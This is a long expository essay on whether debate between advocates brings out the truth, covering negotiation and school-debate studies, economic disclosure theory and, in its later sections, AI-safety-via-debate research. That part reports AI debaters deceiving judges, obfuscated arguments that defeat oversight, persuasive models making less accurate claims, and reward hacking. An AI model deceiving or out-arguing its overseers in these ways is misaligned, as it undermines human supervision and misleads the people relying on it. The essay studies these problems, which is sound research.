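The participants were 49 pairs of business students. In the 26 pairs who did not list the weaknesses in their case, plaintiffs expected about $21,800 more from the judge than defendants did, and 9 pairs failed to settle. In the 23 pairs who did, the gap was about $4,700, and 1 pair failed to settle. With so few pairs, the true gap in the second group could be zero or well over $10,000, so the list may not have eliminated the bias. But it evidently reduced the bias, and it saved the participants about half of their legal fees.

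This worked even though an hour of listening to opponents did little for the tournament debaters. Perhaps people take an objection more seriously when they have thought of it themselves, whereas a debater who hears one from an opponent is already composing a reply. Or the difference may just be that nobody had asked the students to give a speech. No experiment has compared the two directly, but it would be easy to ask debaters to list the weaknesses in their own case during preparation and see whether the 7-point gap changes.

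### The quarrel over school debate

A shift of a few points on a motion somebody argued this morning is one thing, and a lasting habit of biased reasoning would be another. In October 2019 the philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca Hovagimian accused school debate of teaching the habit, in a New York Times essay that the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Are school debate competitions bad for our political discourse?*

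Ellis and Hovagimian argue that a debating team starts with a conclusion and works backwards to the reasons. Students do not ask what they believe or should believe. They listen to opponents for points to attack, and they never practise changing their minds. Schools give prizes to whoever does this best, which presents it as a model of good thinking. Ellis and Hovagimian quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought a good debater's strength lay "in his skill in defending a preconception come what may." They see the same style of reasoning in politicians and pundits, many of whom learned to argue on school teams.

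They accept that lawyers need this kind of reasoning, and that preparing both sides of a debate can teach students there is more to an opposing view than they had thought. But they prefer the Ethics Bowl, a competition in which Hovagimian had taken part and coached. A team gets a question, such as when the use of military drones is morally permissible, and defends whatever answer it has reached. The other team and the judges raise problems with that answer. The two teams may even agree, in which case the one that reasons, listens and responds better wins.

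In *Policy Debate Training*, Rebecca Steiner and Edward Panetta of the University of Georgia replied on behalf of policy debate, the American format with a year-long topic. Their main complaint is that the critics looked only at the speeches. Students spend most of a season finding and checking sources and arguing over strategy with teammates who see the topic differently. They also have to listen closely, because a team that fails to answer its opponents' actual claims will probably lose.

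Student debaters argue both sides of the same topic, often within one weekend. Steiner and Panetta argue that debaters who always defended one side would come to identify with it and treat the other as something to discredit. A student who will soon have to argue her opponents' case has a reason to understand it.

Rusk and Razzak concede more in *In Defense of Debate*. They admit that competitive debate suffers from gamesmanship, jargon and a tendency for every argument to end with a prediction of nuclear war. But they doubt that letting teams choose their own answers would help, because students from similar backgrounds would tend to reach similar answers and to pick ones the judges already liked. Their example is a school topic on whether the US government should prioritize reducing its debt over economic growth. Many students live in places where nobody would ask them to defend one of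 those positions, and assigning sides at random forces them to do so. Even if they don't change their minds, they learn where their view is weak.

Tournament experiments show that arguing an assigned side shifts debaters' beliefs towards it. This worries critics of competitive debate and encourages its defenders, so both can cite the experiments. Whether the shift is harmful depends on what the debater believed beforehand. Arguing for her existing view may make her more certain than the evidence allows, while arguing against it may make her more moderate.

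### Which of these claims has anyone tested?

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) tested the claim about switching sides fairly directly in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*. They randomly assigned 203 students to defend either their own position or the opposite one on divisive policies such as abortion laws. Some students debated a partner in an anonymous text chat, while others wrote a statement. To win, they had to convince judges that they had the better argument and that they really held the view, which encouraged assigned speakers to sound like the sincere opponents Mill wanted.

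Students who debated against their own view moved about 0.6 standard deviations towards the side they had to defend. At follow-up, typically four weeks later, they were still about 0.5 standard deviations from where they had started. Students who debated for their own view also moved slightly towards the other side, so arguing for what they believed did not make them more extreme, at least when they had an opponent. By the follow-up, the gap between the two groups of debaters had narrowed enough that it could have been chance. Among students who only wrote, the extra shift from arguing the opposite side was larger and lasted, but there were just 52 of them, and the researchers had not randomly assigned students to write or debate.

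Gamba and colleagues also asked students how warmly they felt towards people who disagreed with them. Those who had debated against their own view felt warmer, both straight away and weeks later. But they did not differ reliably from those who had debated for it, so the study gives little support to the idea that switching sides produces the goodwill. No student in the study argued both sides, as policy debaters do all year. It seems plausible that successive shifts in opposite directions would roughly cancel, leaving a student who knows both cases well and leans towards neither, but nobody has tested this.

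There is better evidence on how debate affects schoolwork. Schueler and Larned (2023), in *Interscholastic policy debate promotes critical thinking and college-going*, followed 3,515 students in Boston public schools who joined a policy debate team at some point over ten years. Students who volunteer for debate already read better than their classmates, so comparing the two groups would overstate debate's benefits. The researchers therefore compared each debater's test scores in years on the team with the same student's scores in other years.

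Students' reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in the years they debated, or about two-thirds of a normal year's progress. Brookings' *How competitive debate can improve public education* compares this with an average of about 0.05 for reading programmes tested in randomised trials. The students who had been the weakest readers in elementary school gained the most, at 0.24. Schueler and Larned, who conducted the study, write in Education Next's *Resolved* that the gains were larger on questions about the main idea of a passage or the evidence for a claim than on grammar and vocabulary.

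The reading result is fairly convincing because the students' maths barely improved. If they had joined the team just as they were becoming keener on school, their maths should have improved too. However, a new interest in politics could lead someone both to join a debate team and to read more.

The results for graduation are more doubtful. About 80% of debaters finished high school within five years, compared with 68% of similar students at schools without a team, and 53% went on to college, compared with 41%. The researchers could not compare the same students with and without debate, and teenagers who give up weekends for tournaments may be more likely to graduate anyway. Steiner and Panetta cite a study of the Chicago league that has similar findings and is open to the same doubt.

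None of this answers Ellis and Hovagimian, who never claimed that debaters read badly. A student can become much better at finding the evidence for a claim and still use the skill only on claims she dislikes. Schueler and Larned did not measure whether debaters became better at seeing other people's points of view, and they list this as a question for future research. The nearest thing to evidence on the lasting habit is the smaller factual gap among experienced tournament debaters. The critics would predict the opposite, but the difference could be due to who stays in debating. A list of famous politicians who debated at school shows nothing about the effect of debating without some idea of how they would have turned out if they had not debated.

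Fiala (2017) registered an experiment, *Academic Debate*, to test much of this in Czech high schools. A coin toss decided which classes would get four debating workshops over a school year. Fiala planned to measure students' reasoning, ability to spot fake news, competitiveness, and willingness to cooperate with people unlike themselves. The final sample was 650 students in 30 classes, and data collection ended in January 2019. The registry entry, which Fiala last updated in March 2024, lists no paper or results.

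## In theory, when does a contest between advocates bring out the truth?

Even if debaters could argue for a side without coming to believe it, a judge would still have to work out the answer from what they chose to tell him. Theorists have studied when he could do this, mostly by asking what rational advocates would reveal.

### What a hired argument is evidence of

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) tells a story about two sealed boxes at an auction, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs suggest which box it is, but none is perfectly reliable. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes his conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Then he fills the space above with signs that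 favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

Nothing he writes above that last line can make it a better guide to where the diamond is. If the owners can't read the signs themselves, they can learn only who paid more from his conclusion. A curious person would list all the signs first and might then write that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Her number is evidence about the boxes because she would have written a different one if the signs had been different.

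The facts an arguer selects may still be true, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a coin to show how a listener should treat them. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If he had planned to report those three tosses whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If he instead reports every head and omits every tail, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

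So the listener has to consider what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that a listener's confidence should rise while an advocate keeps producing points and drop sharply when he stops. Suppose, with the same coin, that the speaker says "heads" once for each head and the listener knows there were ten tosses. After the third "heads", the listener should be about 59% confident that the coin favours heads, since there may be more to come. If the speaker then stops, the listener's confidence should fall to about 6%.

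When an advocate's conclusion is fixed in advance, listeners therefore learn mainly from what the advocate was unable to say. A lawyer with a bad case may sound as confident as one with a good case, but should run out of material sooner. To notice this, a listener needs to know roughly how much material a good case would have produced, and newcomers to the subject usually don't. A time limit makes it even harder to notice, because speakers in a format such as British Parliamentary talk for seven minutes whether they have used up their best points or barely started on them.

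Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People annoyed by an argument generally know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to imagine that the speaker is hiding better ones. Someone new to a question who has heard only one side should be the most careful.

The obvious remedy is for the owner of box A to hire an arguer too. Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed arguers would be almost as good as one curious inquirer, and that courts work on this theory. But he limits the claim to two boxes. Many real questions have more than two possible answers, and the right one may be something neither side was hired to defend.

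### When opponents reveal everything

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when competing advocates give a decision-maker all the relevant facts. In their theory, the parties can withhold information but can't make it up, because whatever they provide can be verified.

Suppose a builder has damaged a house and the repairs cost £60,000. The owner and the builder both have copies of the invoices. If the judge is leaning towards £40,000, the owner gains by producing the invoices, and if the judge is leaning towards £80,000, the builder does. Any mistake hurts one of the two, and whoever it hurts can correct it. The judge doesn't need to know anything about building or be particularly suspicious of either party.

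Gentzkow and Kamenica's general result in *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) is that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. In an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour. This is the strongest theoretical argument for adversarial formats. It doesn't require either party to be honest or fair-minded, only to pursue its own interests.

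A single party may be enough to bring out the truth if the judge is shrewd enough. Suppose a car seller has an inspection report that scores the car from 1 to 10, and the buyer knows the report exists. A seller with a 10 will show it. The buyer can then infer that any seller who keeps quiet has a 9 or less, so a seller with a 9 will show it too, and so on down to the worst cars. But if some sellers never had an inspection, the buyer can't infer much from silence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and that it is not generally sufficient when he isn't. His job is easier when the parties have strongly opposed interests, because they then correct each other.

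These conditions are hard to meet. Tournament debaters, for instance, can't check an opponent's figures during a round. In the repair dispute, both parties knew the truth and had the documents. The argument for such contests no longer holds if neither party knows the answer, or if the one who would benefit from it can't prove it.

Sometimes competitors also prefer to keep the public ignorant. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each selling a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can publish test results that would tell every patient how well its drug would work for them, or publish nothing. These choices give each company the following share of all patients.

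| | Rival publishes nothing | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company publishes | 20% | 34% |

A company sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does. So neither publishes, and each sells to 25%, though each would sell to 34% if both published. If they merged, they would publish, so competition in this market leaves patients knowing less.

The result changes if each company can test the other's drug. Each would then gain by publishing the truth about its rival, and patients could learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is sure not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, only if each party could supply on its own any additional information that all of them could supply together. Debate meets this condition fairly well, since much of each side's task is to attack the other's case. But opponents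 can do that only if they have access to the evidence, and a laboratory's unpublished notebooks may be available to only one side.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that disclosure is free, that everyone discloses at once, and that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages. The very fast speeches in American policy debate show that the last assumption can fail. When parties speak in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of prompting the others to reveal more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when it is costly to disclose verifiable facts, an extra informed party can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each party may disclose less if it expects another to disclose.

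### Twenty pieces of evidence and ten places

Limited space can make a debate a surprisingly poor guide to the truth even when nobody lies. Suppose a question has two possible answers and twenty pieces of evidence bear on it. Each piece independently points to the true answer with probability 0.6 and to the false one with probability 0.4, so its Bayes factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

In a typical case, twelve pieces of evidence point to the true answer and eight to the false one. The eight cancel out eight of the twelve, leaving four, so the combined Bayes factor is 1.5⁴, or about 5. A judge who began 50% confident in the true answer and saw all twenty pieces would end about 84% confident.

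Now suppose each side may present only five pieces of evidence. The side with twelve and the side with eight each pick five, so the judge sees five against five. He would see the same thing if the split were 15 to 5, or if the false answer had more evidence. This happens whenever each side has at least five pieces, which is about 95% of the time. Five against five is equally probable whichever answer is true, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the judge should stay at 50%.

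The table compares this with other ways of informing the judge. In every case he picks the answer for which he has seen more evidence, and tosses a coin if the two are tied.

| What the judge sees | How often he picks the true answer |
|---|---|
| All twenty pieces | 81% |
| Ten pieces drawn at random | 73% |
| One piece drawn at random | 60% |
| Five pieces chosen by each side | 53% |

The judge would do better to look at one piece of evidence at random than to watch the debate. The useful information is how much evidence each side had, but he can't tell that from the debate because the two advocates nearly always show him five genuine pieces each.

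Letting each side present more evidence solves the problem. When each can present eight pieces, the judge is right about 70% of the time. When each can present ten, he does as well as if he had seen everything, because he can see when a side has fewer than ten. A judge who understands the set-up can learn a lot from a shortage. If one side presents five pieces and the other can find only four, the full split must be 16 to 4, which has a Bayes factor of about 130, whereas counting only the pieces presented would give 1.5.

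The side with twelve pieces of evidence would like to tell the judge that it has twelve and its opponents have eight. If the judge could check this, that statement would be more useful to the judge than the five pieces. But somebody has to compile the full list, decide what counts as a separate piece and weigh the weak ones, and the two sides will probably disagree about all of that. A neutral review of the evidence before the debate might help more than longer speeches.

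The example also understates the value of advocates, because it treats every piece of evidence as equally strong. Advocates convey the balance of many weak facts poorly, but they are good at finding a decisive one. If one of the twenty pieces were a clear photograph of the thief, the side it helped would always present it, whereas a random draw of ten would miss it half the time.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reached a similar conclusion about courts, finding that neither an adversarial court nor an ideal neutral investigator is always better. In their model, the court bases its estimate on the difference between the two parties' most favourable pieces of evidence, while the investigator takes the average of a sample.

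### Two advocates or one investigator?

So far we have assumed that the evidence is already available. Usually somebody has to find it, and this gives advocates an advantage that the twenty-piece example leaves out.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider someone who must hire people to gather information, can't see how hard they work, and can pay them only according to the resulting decision. For example, a government might hire one consultant to look for reasons both for and against building a dam. If she finds strong reasons on both sides, they cancel out, and the decision and her pay are the same as if she had found nothing. So once she has found good reasons for the dam, she has little incentive to look for reasons against it. Hiring one person to argue for the dam and another to argue against it gives each a clear incentive to search. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's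 summary, two such advocates either produce more information than one unbiased agent or cost less to employ.

This seems a good description of litigation, where people spend months looking for a document that helps them win. It is less convincing when the client can inspect the work itself, or when investigators care about their reputation for getting things right. Colleagues can recognise and reward a scientist for reporting strong evidence on both sides of a question, even if the report doesn't change any decision.

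Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties (the adversarial procedure) with one who investigates the matter himself (the inquisitorial procedure). Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if nobody proves anything.

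Suppose a tenant claims that the landlord never repaired the boiler, and the judge starts out thinking this is 50% likely. If the landlord did repair it, he can prove it 80% of the time, because he usually keeps receipts. If he didn't, the tenant has only a 30% chance of proving it. When neither proves anything, the judge should suspect the landlord, who would probably have had a receipt if he had made the repair. The chance that he never repaired the boiler is then 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. If the judge puts the burden of proof on the landlord, she is wrong only when he made the repair but can't prove it, which happens in 10% of all cases. An investigator who finds proof 55% of the time, whichever side is right, and otherwise tosses a coin would be wrong in 22.5% of cases.

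The judge has to know which side would normally have proof. If tenant and landlord could each prove their case 55% of the time, the judge would learn nothing from silence, and in this example the hearing would do no better than the investigator. Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that Shin's advocates together start with more information than the investigator, because each receives a separate piece while the investigator receives only one.

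A courtroom-style experiment by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues, also from 2000, suggests that the better procedure depends on who knows the hidden facts. Questioning by a judge uncovered more of them when only one party knew them, while adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had some idea of them. This fits the theory well, because an opponent who has no idea that a damaging document exists can't ask for it.

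Other models include drawbacks that Shin's leaves out. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial trials achieve any given quality of justice at a lower cost to society. But what people can spend on investigating depends mainly on their own wealth, so the inquisitorial procedure may still be better overall. Unequal resources must also be a problem in a public debate when one side can pay for months of research and the other has to prepare in the evenings.

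Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models a court in which each party can test the other's evidence to persuade the judge that the other has held something back. Without proper safeguards, this makes the court's decisions worse, which is surprising because cross-examination seems like the obvious cure for selective evidence. Part of the reason is presumably that a witness who has hidden nothing can still look evasive.

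### Is reasoned argument on the side of truth?

In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a more general case for debate. He calls violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for whichever side is right or wrong. He considers rhetoric symmetric too, since Martin Luther King and Hitler could both move a crowd, and says the same of documentaries. A health agency can film a touching story about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose life its research saved. People who rely on these methods can win only by luck, which should even out over time.

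Alexander argues that logical debate is asymmetric because, under ideal conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence, and its opponents can't match that by trying harder. He admits that debate is slow and persuades people only partially. When he published an essay against voting for Donald Trump, several Trump supporters commented that it had moved them a little, though not enough to change their vote. These commenters already followed his blog and chose to respond, so their comments are evidence that argument can move some people, but not that it moves people towards the truth.

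He claims that reasoned debate has a truth advantage, meaning that a side persuades more often when its position is correct than when it is false. The theory supports him when the conditions of Milgrom and Roberts hold. In the repair dispute, the invoices help only the party the judge is about to treat unfairly. But the advantage shrinks quickly when the conditions fail. With twenty pieces of evidence and five places each, a side wins 52.5% of the time when it is right and 47.5% when it is wrong, an advantage of only 5 percentage points.

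Alexander would probably reply that a small advantage is enough. He compares truth to a weak signal that many people can detect by averaging their readings. This works if the readings are independent. If the true side wins 52.5% of debates, the majority verdict from a thousand of them will be right about 94% of the time. However, debates about the same twenty pieces of evidence aren't independent, and a thousand of them would usually produce five against five every time.

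Debate could also put the true side at a disadvantage. Alexander's essay replies to an article by the journalist Tim Harford, who worried that a bold, memorable lie beats a fiddly set of facts. In a short debate, it may well do so. Even if Alexander is right about ideal conditions, a particular format could still reward the wrong side.

Alexander sets fairly strict conditions. The two people must be talking directly to each other, want to be there, respect each other, and stick to a question they have agreed on. Each must accept that the other might change his or her mind. There should be no audience cheering for quick, biting replies, and they should be able to look things up. Tournament rounds and televised debates don't meet several of these conditions. The kind of exchange Alexander defends is much closer to Walton's persuasion dialogue, in which two people with opposing views owe each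 other honest answers, than to a contest with a winner.

### Checking an argument too long to read

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to check. Two AI systems would argue for different answers, and a human would judge which was more truthful and useful. The debate is meant to help the judge find the truth when they couldn't do so alone.

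A contest between advocates works best when the debaters can narrow a large disagreement to one small point. Suppose one debater claims that a company spent a certain sum last year, based on a million receipts. No judge could read them all. The debater splits the total into ten parts, and his opponent picks the part she says is wrong. He splits that part into ten, she picks again, and after six rounds they reach a single receipt, which the judge can read. If the total is false, at least one part must be false at every stage, so an opponent who knows the accounts can trace the error to a single receipt.

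Irving and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form. A judge who can do only fairly short calculations, and who hears from one adviser he doesn't trust, can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. If he instead hears from two opposed debaters who both play perfectly, he can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The result is about perfect players, so we can't use it to predict how well real debaters would do.

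The opponent in this example knows where the error is. Suppose instead that she is convinced from long experience of such companies that the total is wrong, but doesn't know which receipt is false. If there is only one false receipt and she guesses at every stage, she will reach it one time in a million. The other debater may not know where it is either, so making him answer honestly wouldn't help. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are sound and the judge can't tell them from the flawed ones.

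In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each step is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then has to choose a step and argue that the estimator's probability for it is wrong, and they repeat the process on that step.

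In a simplified version with a hundred steps, the estimator might give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she can doubt the conclusion while accepting that each step is probably true. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, he will struggle to show that any of her probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one.

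An important assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the steps don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose each of the hundred steps is really 99.9% likely to be true. The conclusion is then about 90% likely, but an estimator who says 99% for each step would put it at 37%. Her error on each step is less than one percentage point, which the prover would find very hard to demonstrate. So a sound argument can lose if it depends on many steps all being true. An argument with several independent lines of support is much safer, since a small mistake about one of them makes little difference to the conclusion.

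## When the right answer is known, how often does the side defending it win?

Theorists can describe when the side with the right answer should win a debate, but they need experiments to find out how often it does. Tournament results don't help much, because most motions have no agreed answer. Researchers have therefore staged debates on questions they already knew the answers to. One debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who lacks some of the information. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who heard only one advocate, or none.

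Most of these experiments come from AI research. They test the proposal by Irving and colleagues that people could supervise AI systems by judging debates between them. In the experiments, the debaters may be people or AI models.

The judge's accuracy can be converted into the measures used earlier. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a side wins 80% of debates when it has the right answer and 20% when it has the wrong one. The truth advantage is then 60 percentage points, and a win has a Bayes factor of 80/20, or 4. If the judge is right 55% of the time, the truth advantage is 10 points and the Bayes factor is about 1.2.

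### Arguing about science fiction

The early experiments used hard questions about long texts, often old science fiction stories. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying off a group of people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The story has no bounty hunters, but the writer who had to defend the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives in good condition.

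In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew the text to write one argument for each answer. Judges who had only a short time to look through the text did no better with the arguments than without them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the researchers then hired professional writers to add rebuttals, but these didn't help either.

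In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge except for short passages that the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. On average the judge saw 3.5% of the story. The judge could also ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In a second set of sessions, the judge questioned a single advocate, whom the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both kinds of session with the AI model GPT-4 in place of the students.

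A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger AI model for all the debaters, and both people and AI models as judges. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer out of two. A dash means the researchers did not run that comparison.

| Experiment | Judges | No advocate | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
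|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People with limited time to read the text | 75% | – | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People who could not see the story | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | People who could not see the story | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People who could not see the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
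| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models that could not see the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Chance alone would produce a lead as big as the student debaters' 10 points about one time in 25. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added the single-advocate sessions several months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed over that time. But Khan and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction.

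GPT-4 seems to have done badly in the earlier experiment because it was bad at deceiving judges. When arguing alone for the wrong answer, it fooled them 13% of the time, compared with 40% for the students. A lone advocate is therefore more likely to mislead judges if he or she is skilled.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI models as both debaters and judges. Debate beat a single advocate on all nine, but it clearly beat having no advocate only on the tasks where the researchers had hidden a text from the judge. On the others, the judge gained little or nothing from the debate. The evidence up to early 2024 had suggested that debate worked as long as the debaters were competent.

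### Why the results differ

Hiding the text from the judge makes a large difference. The judges in the 2022 experiments could look at the story, so they needed less help. Kenton and colleagues also let some judges read the hidden text, and those judges did at least as well as the ones who saw a debate. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the AI judge scored 76% after a debate but more than 92% when it could read the story. Debate seems to be useful when the judge can't read the evidence, but less useful than reading it.

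The checked quotations probably matter even more. In some debates, Khan and colleagues showed the AI judge only the quotations, and it was considerably more accurate than when it saw the arguments too, while seeing only the arguments made it less accurate. So the arguments, on balance, helped the side with the wrong answer.

This also helps to explain the results from 2022. All the judges in the rebuttal experiment saw the quotations that the writers had picked, but only some saw the arguments. Parrish and colleagues had already found that the quotations were helpful. Seeing the arguments as well did not help the judges. In these experiments advocates were most valuable for finding evidence, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, in which a client hires opposed advocates because they search harder.

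A defender of debate could fairly point out that nobody would have picked those quotations without a side to defend. Readers can also do without argument more easily when the evidence is a sentence from a story. Most people would get very little from a page of raw genetic data without an explanation.

Doing better than a single advocate is a weak standard for debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers made that advocate defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge then had no other source of information. Someone deciding whether to hold a public debate would usually want to compare it with a good neutral summary, which none of these experiments included.

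Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael added a more useful comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Two AI advocates each argued to a judge for a different answer, without seeing the other's arguments. The judge did almost as well as with a real debate, so most of the benefit came from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

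Rebuttal may matter more when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Zachary Kenton and colleagues weakened an AI judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Letting the first debater reply to the second one's criticism helped with this judge, but in preliminary tests with an ordinary judge it made no difference.

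### Does better persuasion lead to better answers?

The most encouraging result for supporters of debate is that the judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive in an experiment by Khan and colleagues. The researchers had AI debaters write up to 32 versions of each speech and keep the one that another AI model, which couldn't see the story, rated most persuasive. The debaters became more persuasive on both sides, but more so when they had the right answer. When a single advocate used the same method, the judge's accuracy fell.

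This is good evidence for Scott Alexander's claim that reasoned debate favours the truth, at least where the judge can trust the quotations. It also fits what went wrong in the debates between students. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or important evidence. In a little over half of the mistakes with a single advocate, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of someone who was hiding it. More skilful debaters should miss less, but more skilful lone advocates would be better at hiding evidence.

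However, some of the advantage of defending the right answer may come from how companies train AI models. Khan and colleagues used models that their developers had trained to be honest, and these models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A determined human advocate might defend wrong answers much better.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*), got a very different result with AI models that had no opponent. In three experiments, 76,977 people talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information, but where they made the models more persuasive, they also made the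 models' claims less accurate.

These findings are compatible. Khan's debaters had an opponent who could expose a bad argument and software that checked every quotation, and Hackenburg's models had neither. The two teams also measured different kinds of accuracy. Khan and colleagues measured whether the judge reached the right answer, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether the speaker's claims were true. These can differ because a speaker can persuade people of something true with an invented statistic, or of something false with carefully chosen facts.

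### Good arguments that lose

An argument's quality, as a reader would rate it, also differs from its power to persuade. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a fifth model as judge. Before the debates, they asked each model every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its "belief". They dropped any question if rewording the question changed a model's answer.

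The debaters won more often when they defended the answer they believed. But when another AI model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it usually rated the arguments debaters made against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Debaters also tended to cite more evidence and attack their opponents more when arguing against what they believed.

Carro and colleagues take the win rates as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain them. When the researchers repeated a question with different debaters, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, which suggests that it mostly followed those opinions. AI models learn from similar text and probably share many opinions, so a debater who defended its own belief may often have been defending the judge's belief too. Since these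 questions had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the truth has an advantage.

The same study found a large advantage for speaking second. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing of models, presumably because the opponent could not answer that speaker's final points. When both wrote their speeches at the same time, neither had this advantage. The judge was an AI model, and people may be less easily swayed by the last thing they read. But tournament organisers evidently worry about the same problem, since British Parliamentary rules forbid new arguments in the final opposition speech.

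### What the listener already knows

In a debate, an opponent can point out a speaker's mistakes, but someone who hears only one persuader has to rely on their own knowledge to spot them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then had short text conversations with an adviser who tried to persuade them of an assigned answer.

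In the first experiment, the adviser was an AI model, and the final conversation was about a question the participant felt very unsure of. The adviser changed people's minds 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the adviser was about equally persuasive either way.

The truth advantage was larger among more confident people. The researchers combined their four experiments and estimated an advantage of about 1 percentage point for people with a confidence of 50 and about 17 points for people with a confidence of 90. They had not planned this analysis, so the exact figures are less trustworthy than the pattern.

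Nearly all of the advantage came from people who already had the right answer and kept it, rather than from people who switched to it. As confidence rose from 50 to 90, an adviser's estimated chance of talking someone out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of correcting someone who had started with the wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

Some false answers are also much harder to defend than others. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reached on day 10. The answer is day 9. An AI adviser that had to argue for day 5 gave up 54% of the time, because anyone who works through the doubling can see that day 5 is wrong. On 11 of the 30 questions, no AI adviser ever gave up.

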